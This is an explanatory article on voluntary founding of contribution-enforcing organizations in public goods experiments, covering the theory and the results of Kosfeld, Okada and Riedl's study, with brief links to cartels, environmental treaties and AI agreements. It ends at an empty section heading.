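# Voluntary founding of contribution-enforcing organizations: the public goods experiments and their bearing on frontier AI agreements

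## What are the players asked to do?

In a public goods game, several people each decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot, which pays everyone in the group, including those who put in nothing. Economists use the game to study free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others have paid for, and have tested many remedies. One remedy lets the players found a voluntary organization that makes its members contribute and has no power over anyone else. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports the original experiment, in which groups of four mostly founded the organization only when all four had joined. States negotiating a treaty are in a similar position, since no higher authority can make them sign. So are governments or companies that might want to restrain the most advanced AI systems while some of their rivals remain unrestrained.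 How similar these situations are to the experiment depends on the rules of the game.

### The plain game

Each of n players starts with an endowment w and puts some part of it, g, into the pot. The player then earns

w − g + a × (sum of all contributions).

The number a is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), which is the amount each player receives from one unit in the pot. The game is a dilemma because a is below 1 but n times a is above 1. A player who puts in a unit therefore gets back less than a unit, while the group as a whole gets back more.

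In one version of the game, four players each have 20 points and the MPCR is 0.4. Fehr and Gächter (1999) used these numbers in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, and Kosfeld and colleagues used them again in one of their two main treatments. Each point put in the pot returns 0.4 points to every player, including the giver, for a total of 1.6. If everyone gives everything, the pot holds 80 points and each player earns 32, compared with 20 if everyone keeps everything. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot holds 60 points and returns 24 to each player. The three givers end with 24, and the fourth, who also kept 20, ends with 44.

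| Other players who give all 20 points | Earnings from keeping 20 | Earnings from giving 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

In every row, a player earns 12 points more by keeping all 20 points than by giving them, because 20 points in the pot return only 8 to the player who gave them. Game theorists call keeping the dominant choice because it is best whatever the others do, so a player who wants only money does not need to guess what they will do. A player who gives less than 20 still loses 0.6 points for each point given. If all four players keep everything, they earn 20 points each, but they would earn 32 each if they all gave everything.

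An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The plain game has exactly one equilibrium, in which nobody gives anything. That prediction assumes that players care only about their own earnings, which economists call standard preferences.

Most experimenters run the game for many rounds. In repeated play with fixed partners, the same people stay in one group throughout. Fehr and Gächter compared this arrangement with groups drawn at random from a pool of 24 people before each of ten rounds. Fixed partners can react to what the group did earlier, so a player might contribute in round three to keep the others contributing in round four. But if everyone knows which round is the last, purely selfish players have no reason to contribute in that round. That leaves them no reason to contribute in the round before, and so on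 back to the first. Theory therefore predicts that such players will contribute nothing in either kind of group. Kosfeld and colleagues kept their groups together for 20 rounds.

### Punishment, and who pays for it

The usual remedy is to punish free-riding. In the example above, a fine of more than 12 points on anyone who keeps the whole endowment would make giving the better choice. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, sort experiments by who imposes the punishment. Decentralized punishment comes from other players, who have the same role in the game as the person they punish. Centralized punishment comes from an authority or from a mechanism that the experimenter builds into the game. Of the 187 measured effects of punishment and reward they gathered, 102 came from decentralized schemes and 83 from centralized ones.

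Fehr and Gächter's experiment has become a standard example of punishment by fellow players. After each round of contributions the players see what everyone gave, and each may then assign up to ten points to any other player. Each point removes a tenth of that player's earnings from the round. It also costs the punisher, on a rising scale: one token for one point, four tokens for three, 30 tokens for ten. (The instructions avoid the word "punishment" and speak only of assigning points.)

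In the group with one free-rider, the free-rider has earned 44 tokens. Three punishment points would take away 13.2 of them and leave 30.8, slightly less than the 32 that giving would have earned. A single punisher can therefore make free-riding less profitable than giving. But the punisher pays four tokens and drops from 24 to 20, while the other two givers stay at 24. If the free-rider gives more in the next round, all three givers gain equally. Each of them would therefore like the free-rider to be punished, but would prefer that someone else pay for it.

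That is second-order free-riding, which means leaving it to others to provide the thing that stops free-riding. Economists usually credit the idea to Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that self-interested people in a large group will not act for the group's benefit unless each faces a separate reward for joining in or a penalty for staying out. Oliver asked why anyone would supply the reward or the penalty. In Oliver's model, a person who controls such an incentive weighs its cost against the extra cooperation it produces. Everyone who values that cooperation benefits, whether or not they helped to pay for the incentive, so the use of an incentive is itself a public good and people can free-ride on it. Supplying it can still be rational, since the costs of making others contribute may differ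 considerably from the costs of contributing.

One response is to reward the people who reward and punish others. Oliver's example is a workplace fund-raising campaign, where the organizers give business leaders lunches and thank them in the newspaper so that they will press their employees to donate. The same problem then recurs, because somebody still has to pay for the lunches. Oliver also noticed that penalties take fewer resources as they succeed, and that a penalty that works on everybody is never used. This is because penalties go only to people who don't cooperate, while rewards go to everyone who does.

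The threat of punishment changes what people do only if they also believe it. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' plans remain best choices at every later point in the game, whatever has happened before, which rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. In a group that will never meet again, a punisher with standard preferences loses money and gains nothing, so the threat is not credible and, in theory, the opportunity to punish will change nothing.

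Toshio Yamagishi brought the second-order problem into the laboratory in 1986. His subjects played a public goods game and could also pay into a common fund for punishing free-riders, which Ramalingam et al. (2014), in *An individualistic approach to institution formation*, describe as voluntary funding of a sanctioning institution. Balliet and colleagues record 128 participants in Japan, who played in groups of four for 12 rounds, and class the scheme as centralized. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, a 2006 working paper that is an earlier version of Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's study, places it between centralized and decentralized. That classification seems more informative here, because a central mechanism does the punishing but each player decides whether to help fund it. Any player could leave the funding to the others, but the fund could still punish a player who had paid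 nothing into it, which is an important difference from the organization in the founding game.

### Sanctions that nobody can escape

Many experiments leave out the question of who sets up the enforcement. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002) left it out in some conditions, where the experimenters imposed a "law" requiring everyone to give everything. It reopened part of the question in others, where the players voted on the law and two of the three votes were enough to pass it. Each player had 20 points and the MPCR was 0.5, so a player who gave nothing gained 10 points compared with giving everything, before any fine. The fine for giving less than everything was 14 points under a severe version of the law, which is enough to deter a selfish player, and 4 points under a mild version, which is not.

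A vote of this kind lets the group choose its own rules, but no single player can stay outside them. Once two players have passed the law, its fines also apply to the third, who may have voted no. In *State or Nature?*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) also had subjects vote, but between formal and informal sanctions. In other experiments, players choose between a group with sanctions and one without, and those who avoid the sanctions also give up the pot that the sanctions protect.

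Kosfeld and colleagues object that such designs remove the second-order problem before play begins, because nobody can profit from an organization that others have founded. Their example is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. For it to fit these designs, a country that refused to sign would have to lose the benefit of everyone else's lower emissions, or the signatories would have to force it to join, and neither is realistic. Experiments with votes that bind everyone are still a fair model of a town or state that already has the power to tax and fine its citizens, though they model sovereign governments poorly.

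### The founding game

In a model Akira Okada published in 1993, people facing a dilemma of this sort first negotiate over whether to create a body that will enforce their agreement. Its members also bargain over how heavy the punishment should be, as Okada explains in *Cooperation and Institution in Games* (2015). Kosfeld and colleagues extended the model and tested it in the laboratory. Their version fixes the punishment beforehand, which leaves the players three things to decide in each round.

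Each player first says whether they are willing to join an organization whose members must put their full endowment into the pot, without knowing the others' answers. Those who say yes are the participants. In the experiment, each player also guesses how many participants there will be and earns a little extra for guessing well.

The participants then learn how many they are and hold a founding vote, in which each accepts or rejects the organization. It is founded only if all of them accept, and Okada describes each participant as holding a veto. An offer to join therefore doesn't commit a player to very much, because a participant who finds that too few others have offered can still reject the organization. Players who did not offer to join have no vote and cannot join until the next round.

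In the third stage the players contribute. If the participants have founded the organization, they are now its members and all their points go into the pot. Everyone else is an outsider, who learns how large the organization is and then gives any amount, including nothing, and cannot be fined. If the vote has failed, there are no members and all the players are back in the plain game. The next round starts with new offers, so an organization lasts for one round and an outsider in one round may be a member in the next.

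Kosfeld and colleagues set the cost of running the organization at 2 points in total, split equally among its members. Outsiders pay nothing, and members pay only if the vote to form the organization succeeds. Unlike the penalties in Oliver's analysis, this cost remains even when everyone cooperates.

In theory, a member of the organization who holds back some points pays a fine equal to the amount held back. With an MPCR of 0.4, holding back five points gains a member three, and the fine takes five, so a member always loses by holding back. For most of their laboratory sessions, Kosfeld and colleagues dropped the fine and had the members' points go into the pot automatically. They wanted to study the founding of an organization separately from whether it can enforce its rules, so the organization in their main experiment cannot fail to enforce contributions. The instructions never mention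 an "organization" or an "institution". Players say only whether they are willing to bind themselves to contribute their full endowment, so a player who says no is turning down the commitment itself.

Okada concedes that any solvable model must be much simpler than a real negotiation. In this game, the players cannot bargain over terms, and members cannot offer an outsider a better deal or exclude one from the benefits. The game does follow the order in which treaties are usually made. The parties first declare that they are willing, then make a binding decision later, once they know who else is willing.

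It also preserves the second-order problem. With 20 points each and an MPCR of 0.4, if all four players join to form a full organization, each earns 32 points minus half a point for costs, or 31.5. If one player stays out and contributes nothing while the other three form a partial organization, the outsider earns 44 and each member earns 24 minus two thirds of a point for costs, or about 23.3. Each player therefore earns the most as the only outsider, but if all four stay out hoping for this, no organization forms and each earns 20.

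The three participants in that example know, when they vote, that a fourth player has stayed out. If they accept, each earns about 3.3 points more than the 20 they could expect from a group in which nobody gives, and the outsider earns 24 points more than the same 20. Three is the threshold size here, the smallest membership at which members earn more than they would with no organization, so each of them should vote yes if they care only about their own earnings.

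## What does theory predict about who founds the organization?

The threshold size is three when four players have 20 points each and the MPCR is 0.4. Kosfeld and colleagues derive this threshold for any version of the game and then ask which organizations of that size or larger the players would found. The answer depends on whether participants would vote down an organization they would profit from, and whether they mind an outsider earning more than they do.

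### The smallest organization that pays

Suppose s players found an organization and the outsiders give nothing. The pot then holds s times w, and every player in the group receives asw from it. Members have no endowment left and split the running cost c equally, so the organization pays them if

asw − c/s > w.

An outsider also receives asw but keeps w and pays no fee, so it earns w + asw. The threshold size s* is the smallest whole number s that satisfies the condition.

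Each extra member increases total contributions and reduces each member's share of the running cost, so if an organization of a given size benefits its members, every larger one does too. A lone member always loses, because a is below 1. Even an organization of all n players isn't worth founding once the running cost c reaches (an − 1)nw. For four players with 20 points each, that limit is 48 points at an MPCR of 0.4 and 128 points at 0.65, the two values that Kosfeld and colleagues used in the laboratory. The running cost in their experiment was 2 points.

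| Number of members | Member earns (MPCR 0.4) | Outsider earns (MPCR 0.4) | Member earns (MPCR 0.65) | Outsider earns (MPCR 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.33 | 44 | 38.33 | 59 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

Members first earn more than 20 points when the organization has three members at an MPCR of 0.4, or two members at 0.65. The running cost has little effect on these thresholds. Without it, the condition would be s > 1/a, or more than 2.5 members at the lower MPCR and more than about 1.5 at the higher one. The cost would have to reach 12 points to raise either threshold by one member.

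### Any size from the threshold up, or nothing

Kosfeld and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that an organization of at least s* members can form in equilibrium. That means three or four members at an MPCR of 0.4, and two, three or four at 0.65. They also prove that an equilibrium with no organization always exists, however many players offer to join.

At an MPCR of 0.4, the full organization can form in equilibrium if all four players offer to join and each plans to vote yes if all four participate and no otherwise. If one player stays out, the other three vote the organization down, and that player earns 20 points instead of 31.5, so nobody gains by staying out. Kosfeld and colleagues call this all-or-nothing plan a "disciplinary strategy" in their 2006 working paper.

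The equilibrium without an organization also depends on fixed plans, in which every player intends to vote no whatever happens. A participant who switches to yes changes nothing, because the others still vote no. Offering to join is then pointless as well. The vote can therefore fail in equilibrium even if all four players have offered to join and each would gain 11.5 points from the organization.

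Playing many rounds does not narrow the set of predicted outcomes. The working paper includes a proof that, over a fixed number of rounds, any sequence of these outcomes can be an equilibrium, including one where some rounds have an organization and others have none. The players could even take turns as the outsider. At an MPCR of 0.4, a player who was a member for three rounds and an outsider for one would earn 114 points, or 28.5 a round. That is well above 20 but below the 31.5 each player would earn per round with the full organization every time.

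### Why larger organizations lose members

A plan to reject every partial organization can require a player to vote against their own interest. Suppose three of the four players have offered to join at an MPCR of 0.4. If two of them vote yes, the third earns 3.33 points more by voting yes than by voting no. If either of the two votes no, the third player's vote makes no difference.

For players who care only about money, voting no is weakly dominated here, meaning that voting yes never leaves them worse off and sometimes leaves them better off. The plan is still technically subgame perfect, because when two or more participants intend to vote no, none of them can rescue the organization alone, so none has a reason to change. Kosfeld and colleagues doubt that money-maximizing players could credibly commit to such votes, and the would-be outsider might reasonably doubt it too.

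They therefore apply a stricter test. In a strict equilibrium, every player would do worse by changing their own choice, so being no better off isn't enough. A "no" that makes no difference to the result fails this test, and only acceptance passes it when an organization would pay its participants. Once the players expect every paying organization to pass its founding vote, a member of a large one can leave without destroying it. Leaving an organization of s members then brings a gain of

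[w + a(s − 1)w] − [asw − c/s] = (1 − a)w + c/s.

At an MPCR of 0.4, a player who leaves the full organization earns 44 points instead of 31.5. Keeping the endowment accounts for 12 points of the gain, and not paying the fee accounts for the other half point. At an MPCR of 0.65, the first player to leave earns 59 points instead of 51.5, and a second can still gain by leaving the remaining three-member organization, earning 46 instead of 38.33.

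Players stop leaving once the organization is down to s* members. If one of three participants drops out at an MPCR of 0.4, the remaining two would earn only 15 points each as members, so they vote no, and the player who dropped out ends with 20 points instead of 23.33. The fourth player, who stayed out, has no reason to join the other three, because joining would cut that player's earnings from 44 points to 31.5. By Proposition 2, the organization therefore has exactly s* members in a strict equilibrium, which means three of the four players at the lower MPCR and two of the four at the higher one. Detemple and Kosfeld (2023), in *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation*, give this single predicted size as a theoretical reason for requiring a unanimous founding vote instead of a majority.

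The strictness test also removes the case in which nobody offers to join, because a player who offers alone gains and loses nothing, so staying out is not strictly better. Taken literally, though, the test is slightly too strong. If only two players offer at an MPCR of 0.4, both want the vote to fail, but once one votes no, the other's vote has no effect, so that vote has no strict equilibrium. The result about s* needs only the weaker assumption that participants accept every organization that makes them better off and reject every one that doesn't, and that each player's choice about whether to offer is strictly best.

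The predicted outcome leaves the group better off than it would be with no organization, but worse off than if everyone joined. At an MPCR of 0.4, three members and an outsider earn a total of 114 points, compared with 80 with no organization and 126 with the full one. The outsider gets 24 of the 34 extra points. At 0.65, two members and two outsiders earn 142 points out of a possible 206, and the outsiders get 52 of the 62 extra points.

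Theory predicts how many players join but not which ones. At the lower MPCR, any of the four could be the lone outsider, and at the higher one there are six possible pairs of members. Everyone prefers to be outside, and the players must decide simultaneously. Kosfeld and colleagues mention another equilibrium, in which players offer to join with some probability and participants accept any profitable organization. With the experiment's payoffs and an MPCR of 0.4, four identical players would each offer with a probability of 4/9, and three or more would offer only about 23 percent of the time. At 0.65, each would offer with a probability of about 36 percent, and an organization would form about 45 percent of the time. So even players who would never reject a profitable organization might often fail to found one.

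### Cartels and treaties

Economists studying cartels had already met this problem. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers an industry where some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price and produce as much as they want, so they always earn more than the members. George Stigler had remarked in 1950 that other firms will give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

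A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. An organization of s* members meets both conditions. If s* is smaller than the group, an organization that includes every player is not internally stable, provided the players expect the remaining members to go ahead without anyone who leaves.

D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists when there is a finite number of identical firms. Their argument starts from a cartel of one and adds firms for as long as an outsider wants to join. A firm that gains by joining would lose by leaving again, so each new cartel is internally stable. The process must end at the latest when every firm is inside. However, stable cartels can be very small. In one example, with particular demand and cost curves, the only stable size is three in any industry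 of four or more firms. Three firms could move the price a good deal in an industry of four, but not in an industry of a hundred.

Scott Barrett applied the same kind of reasoning to environmental treaties. FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, presents a numerical example from his work in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Countries that sign a treaty cut pollution by the amount that maximizes their combined benefit, while each of the others maximizes its own benefit.

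| Signatories | Each signatory's net benefit | Each non-signatory's net benefit | All ten countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country can join two others without loss, because it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 inside the treaty but 6,200 outside it, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three countries and achieves about 12 percent of the gain that full cooperation would bring. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign, but when many countries share the problem, nearly all of them sign only treaties that add very little. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached the same pessimistic conclusion with a second model, in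 which countries deal with each other repeatedly.

(The phrase "self-enforcing" in that title can mislead. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, point out that it refers to whether countries stay in an agreement, and that most such models ignore the separate problem of making members comply.)

These models share the founding game's logic, but members stay for a different reason. When a firm leaves a cartel, the price falls, and when a country leaves one of Barrett's treaties, the remaining signatories cut their pollution by less. Members in the founding game, however, must always contribute everything, so a departure either leaves the others' contributions unchanged or, at s*, stops the organization altogether. This makes the last few members unusually important, and the outcome depends heavily on what participants do when someone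 has stayed out.

### Members who mind being behind

So far the participants have cared only about their own earnings. But a member who earns 23.33 points beside an outsider with 44 may well resent it. Economists call a willingness to give up money to avoid earning less, or more, than others inequality aversion. Kosfeld and colleagues use the version that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999 to explain why people free-ride in some experiments and pay to punish free-riders in others. If player i earns uᵢ, that player's utility is

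Uᵢ = uᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(uⱼ − uᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] × Σ max(uᵢ − uⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other players. Alpha (α) measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and beta (β) how much the player dislikes being ahead. Both work on average gaps, since the formula divides by the number of other players. Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, and that β lies between 0 and 1. Setting both numbers to zero brings back standard preferences.

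Members of the same organization all earn the same, so a member falls behind only the outsiders, and falls behind each of them by w + c/s. With three members and one outsider this gap is 20.67 points. Dividing it by three, the number of other players, gives 6.89. At an MPCR of 0.4 the member's utility is therefore 23.33 − 6.89α, compared with 20 if there is no organization and everyone earns the same. The member prefers no organization if

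α > (23.33 − 20)/6.89 = 0.48.

The same calculation at an MPCR of 0.65 gives (38.33 − 20)/6.89, or 2.66. Kosfeld and colleagues report 2.23 for this case, the value their formula gives at an MPCR of 0.6.

The difference between 0.48 and 2.66 is large because a higher MPCR raises members' earnings without changing the gap between their earnings and the nonmember's. A participant who rejects the three-member organization gives up 3.33 points at the lower MPCR and 18.33 at the higher one. If inequality aversion drives rejections, participants should accept a three-member organization more readily at an MPCR of 0.65.

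Aversion can also raise the threshold size only part of the way to four. At an MPCR of 0.65, two members would earn 25 points each, 21 less than each outsider, so a member with an α above about 0.36 rejects a two-member organization. If everyone in the group had an α of 1, they would reject a two-member organization but accept a three-member one. At an MPCR of 0.4, the same players would accept only the full organization.

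The main effect of inequality aversion is that it can make the threat to reject a three-member organization credible. A selfish participant who votes it down loses money and gains nothing. But at the lower MPCR, a participant with an α of 1 prefers rejection, which leaves everyone with 20 points, and so will carry out the threat without having committed to it. A selfish player who believes this will join, because joining now leads to 31.5 points and staying out leads to 20. A few people who dislike being behind can therefore induce selfish players to join.

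Proposition 3 gives the number of such people needed, assuming that no player dislikes being ahead enough to contribute as an outsider. The full organization is then a strict equilibrium if and only if at least two players have an α above the value at which they reject an organization that lacks just one player. Two are needed because if there were only one, that player could stay out and the other three would accept the organization without them.

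If n − 1 players are this averse, the full organization is the only one that can form in equilibrium. At an MPCR of 0.4, two such players are enough, because any three-member organization would include at least one of them and a two-member organization would be unprofitable for its members. At 0.65, two may not be enough, because the other two players could found a two-member organization if they don't much mind earning less than others.

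These predictions assume that the players know one another's preferences, which people who meet in a laboratory do not. Consider a selfish player at an MPCR of 0.4 who expects the other three to offer to join and is sure that the full organization would pass. Joining earns 31.5 points. Staying out earns 44 if the others go ahead without the player and 20 if they don't, so it earns more on average only if the chance that they go ahead is above 48 percent. At an MPCR of 0.65, the chance has to be above 81 percent. The higher MPCR therefore makes staying out riskier, even though it also makes the others' threat to reject a smaller organization harder to believe.

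Inequality aversion also does not remove the equilibrium in which no organization forms. Everyone earns 20 in that equilibrium, so there is no inequality to object to, and a single "yes" still cannot change the result of the vote. Inequality aversion can rule out every organization except the full one, but it does not guarantee that the full one forms.

Some players may dislike being ahead so strongly that they contribute even as outsiders. An outsider who contributes a point loses 1 − a of it and narrows the lead over every other player by one point, so contributing is worthwhile if β is above 1 − a. This threshold is 0.6 at an MPCR of 0.4 and 0.35 at an MPCR of 0.65. Participants then have less reason to reject a partial organization, because the outsider contributes too. Under Proposition 4, the full organization is still a strict equilibrium if two players are averse enough to being behind,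 as before, and each player who would contribute as an outsider has a β above 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 in a group of four. The second condition depends only on the fee, because these players would give everything anyway. Joining costs such a player half a point, while staying out leaves that player two thirds of a point ahead of each member.

### What should change in a larger group

The threshold size does not depend on n if the MPCR stays the same. At 0.4, three members would be enough in a group of forty. But in many real problems each person's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. In 2025 Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, adapted the game to this case by setting the MPCR at δ/n, where δ is the total return to the group from one unit in the pot. Each member pays a fixed fee c instead of a share of a common cost. The smallest organization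 that pays its members then contains a fixed fraction of the group,

s*/n = (w + c)/(δw),

before rounding up to a whole player. With 10 points each, a fee of 1 and a δ of 2.4, the fraction is 46 percent, so s* is two in a group of four, four in a group of eight and six in a group of twelve. If players cared only about money, the share of the group that joins should be the same in all three.

The prediction is less clear if players are averse to inequality. In a larger group, a single outsider adds less to the average gap in earnings, and an organization that lacks only one player earns its members more. The α (dislike of earning less than others) needed to reject such an organization is therefore 1.9 in a group of four, 6.4 in a group of eight and 11 in a group of twelve, and the last of these is extraordinarily high. For organizations that include three quarters of the group, the values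 are much closer, at 1.9, 2.2 and 2.3.

Detemple and Kosfeld explain two other effects that group size could have. People may care less about inequality in a larger group, which would also make partial organizations easier to found. But a larger group is more likely to contain at least one person who cares enough about inequality to veto a partial organization.

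## What did the original experiment find?

If players cared only about money, three of the four should found the organization at an MPCR of 0.4, and two of the four at 0.65. Players who strongly dislike earning less than others might found only an organization that included all four. Kosfeld and colleagues tested which of these happens. At both MPCRs, most of the organizations that players founded included all four of them, and players voted down most of the smaller ones that would have raised their earnings.

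### The treatments

Kosfeld and colleagues ran the experiment with 164 people at the University of Amsterdam's CREED laboratory. Players could found an organization in two treatments, IF40 and IF65, where IF stands for institution formation and the number gives the marginal per capita return (MPCR). In the two control treatments, PG40 and PG65, they played only the plain public goods game.

| Treatment | MPCR | Can players found an organization? | People | Groups of four |
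|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF40 | 0.4 | Yes | 44 | 11 |
| IF65 | 0.65 | Yes | 44 | 11 |
| PG40 | 0.4 | No | 40 | 10 |
| PG65 | 0.65 | No | 36 | 9 |

Each participant took part in only one treatment. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds, so each founding treatment produced 220 rounds of play. Sessions lasted about two hours, and participants earned €23.90 on average.

Players guessed the number of participants by stating how likely each possible number was, and a quadratic scoring rule set their payment for these answers. Players were paid less the further their stated probabilities were from what happened, and a player who wanted the highest average payment did best by answering honestly.

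People who play together for 20 rounds react to one another, so their choices are not independent. Kosfeld and colleagues therefore treat each group's average as one observation in their statistical tests, which leaves only 11 observations on each side when comparing IF40 with IF65. Tests on samples this small can detect large differences but will often miss moderate ones.

The experiment took place in a university laboratory, and the subjects were presumably mostly students. They could not talk to each other during the game. (The instructions that Detemple and Kosfeld later adapted from this experiment forbid any communication.) Real negotiators talk, which might help them win over a reluctant party or agree to go ahead without it.

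### How many organizations formed, and how large they were

Players usually offered to join, doing so in 726 of 880 decisions in IF40 and 671 of 880 in IF65. At least one player offered in every round of IF40 and in all but four rounds of IF65.

Participants founded 43 percent of the proposed organizations in IF40 (95) and 61 percent in IF65 (132). The difference is not statistically significant. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments did not differ, is above 0.14.

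| Number of members | Organizations founded in IF40 | Organizations founded in IF65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 4 | 79 | 90 |
| Total | 95 | 132 |

Full organizations made up 83 percent of those founded in IF40 and 68 percent in IF65. Players rarely accepted an organization smaller than the threshold size, with only one in IF40 and five in IF65, but most organizations were larger than the threshold. Only 15 in each treatment had exactly the size that the strict equilibrium predicts. The average size was 3.82 members in IF40 and 3.49 in IF65, again without a significant difference.

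The percentages for full organizations exclude rounds in which no organization formed. Across all rounds, groups had a full organization 36 percent of the time in IF40 and 41 percent in IF65. In IF40, no organization formed in 125 of the 220 rounds, making this the most common outcome.

Groups founded organizations more often with practice. In their 2006 working paper, Kosfeld and colleagues report that only one or two of the 11 groups in IF40 founded one in the earliest rounds, but eight did in rounds 18 and 19. In IF65 the number rose from four groups in each of the first two rounds to all 11 in round 19. All of this increase came from full organizations, because the number of smaller ones did not change significantly in either treatment. Between the first five rounds and the last five, full organizations rose from 70 to 86 percent of those founded in IF40 and from 48 to 60 percent in IF65.

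The two treatments still differed in the last five rounds, when each had 55 opportunities to found an organization. The published percentages imply that groups in IF40 founded 35, of which five were partial, and that groups in IF65 founded 45, of which 18 were partial. Groups with the higher MPCR therefore founded organizations more often, but they also tolerated an outsider more often.

In the final round of IF65, the number of organizations fell from 11 to six, and the number of full ones from six to three. The drop in IF40 was small and not significant. A player who stays out in the last round does not have to worry about how the others will respond, so some players in IF65 may have joined in earlier rounds mainly to keep the organization going.

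### The founding votes

The implementation rate, the share of proposed organizations that passed the founding vote, depended heavily on how many players had offered to join.

| Participants | Votes in IF40 | Implementation rate in IF40 | Votes in IF65 | Implementation rate in IF65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0% | 18 | 28% |
| 2 | 34 | 3% | 40 | 38% |
| 3 | 65 | 23% | 59 | 37% |
| 4 | 114 | 69% | 99 | 91% |

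In IF40, each member of a three-member organization earns 3.33 points more than if nobody gave anything, yet participants founded only 15 of the 65 they could have founded. In IF65, each member earns 18.33 points more, and participants still accepted only 22 of 59. Across both treatments, participants voted 164 times on partial organizations that had reached the threshold size, and whose members would therefore have gained, and accepted 52 of them, nearly a third.

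A single "no" vote stops an organization, so a low implementation rate doesn't mean that most participants were opposed. If each of three participants independently voted yes 61 percent of the time, all three would vote yes only 23 percent of the time, which is the rate in IF40. The real votes were probably not independent, because the same people voted together round after round, but the example shows how a group can reject most partial organizations even if most of its members would accept them.

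The size of the organization a group voted on also depended on how many people in the group offered to join. A group with one persistent outsider might vote on a three-member organization many times, while a group in which everyone soon offered to join would seldom do so. The 23 percent figure for three participants and the 69 percent figure for four therefore come partly from different groups.

Rejecting a partial organization typically seems to have cost the participants money. The theoretical gain from a partial organization assumes that nobody contributes without one. Players did contribute something without one, which reduces the gain and might have explained the rejections. But outsiders also contributed when there was an organization, giving on average 5.4 of their 20 points in IF40 and 10.1 in IF65, according to the working paper. With these averages, a member of a three-member organization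 earns about 25.5 points in IF40, compared with about 22.5 for the average player after a failed vote. In IF65 the figures are about 45 and 34. These are rough estimates because they mix rounds and groups.

Implementation rates were higher in IF65 for every number of participants. Inequality aversion predicts this difference for partial organizations, but it fits less well with the finding that participants in IF65 were no more likely to accept an organization of three than one of two. The larger organization pays its members far more and leaves one outsider instead of two.

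Full organizations failed more often in IF40 than in IF65, which Kosfeld and colleagues attribute to slower learning. Inequality cannot explain the difference, since all members of a full organization earn the same. In the second half of IF40, 86 percent of full organizations passed the vote, and in the last five rounds 94 percent did, compared with 93 and 90 percent in IF65. By subtraction, only about half of the full organizations proposed in the first ten rounds of IF40 passed.

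Some players offered to join, learned that everyone else had offered too, and then voted no, possibly because people tend to give generously at the start of a public goods game. In PG40, the average contribution in round one was 12.4 points. If the other three players gave that much, a player who gave nothing would earn about 35 points, more than the 31.5 available from the full organization. A selfish player might therefore have hoped, early in the game, to do better without one. But players in IF40 gave only 4.2 points on average after a failed vote, and at that level a player who gave nothing would earn about 25.

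### Did four players join by accident?

Groups might form full organizations even if nobody is aiming for one. Suppose every player in IF40 would be content with three members, but the players can't agree on who should stay out. All four might then offer to join, see that only three are needed, and accept the larger organization because it pays even better.

Kosfeld and colleagues used the belief questions to test the accident story. If it were true, players should mostly have expected three of the four to join in IF40 and two in IF65. They gave these outcomes average probabilities of only 22 and 12 percent, compared with 65 percent for all four joining in IF40 and 61 percent in IF65. The probability they gave to all four joining grew with experience, from 38 to 74 percent between the first and last rounds of IF40 and from 42 to 71 percent in IF65.

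Participants were also nearly right. Based on the number of votes of each size, 63 percent of the time a participant in IF40 was in a group where all four had offered, compared with 59 percent in IF65.

Players who stayed out underestimated how often the other three would all offer to join. According to the working paper, they gave this an average probability of 31 percent in IF40, where it happened 42 percent of the time, and 18 percent in IF65, where it happened 28 percent of the time. Most of them, it seems, were not counting on profiting from an organization of the other three. The last round of IF40 may have been different, because the nine players who stayed out then thought it slightly more likely than not that everyone else would join.

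Suppose a player knows that the other three will offer to join, that the votes will pass at the average rates in the table, and that nobody will give anything unless bound. On average, the player earns about 28 points by joining and 25.5 by staying out in IF40, and about 49 by joining and 34.5 by staying out in IF65. A selfish player who understood how the others voted would have joined in both treatments. This supports Kosfeld and colleagues' description of the outcome as "(almost) equilibrium play", in which most players were responding sensibly to one another.

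The full organization could also be a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because it stands out. Kosfeld and colleagues accept that the beliefs are consistent with this. But a focal point would explain only why players expected everyone to join. It would not explain why three participants usually rejected the organization when they already knew that the fourth had stayed out, since they no longer had to guess anyone's first-stage choice.

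### What happened when one player stayed out

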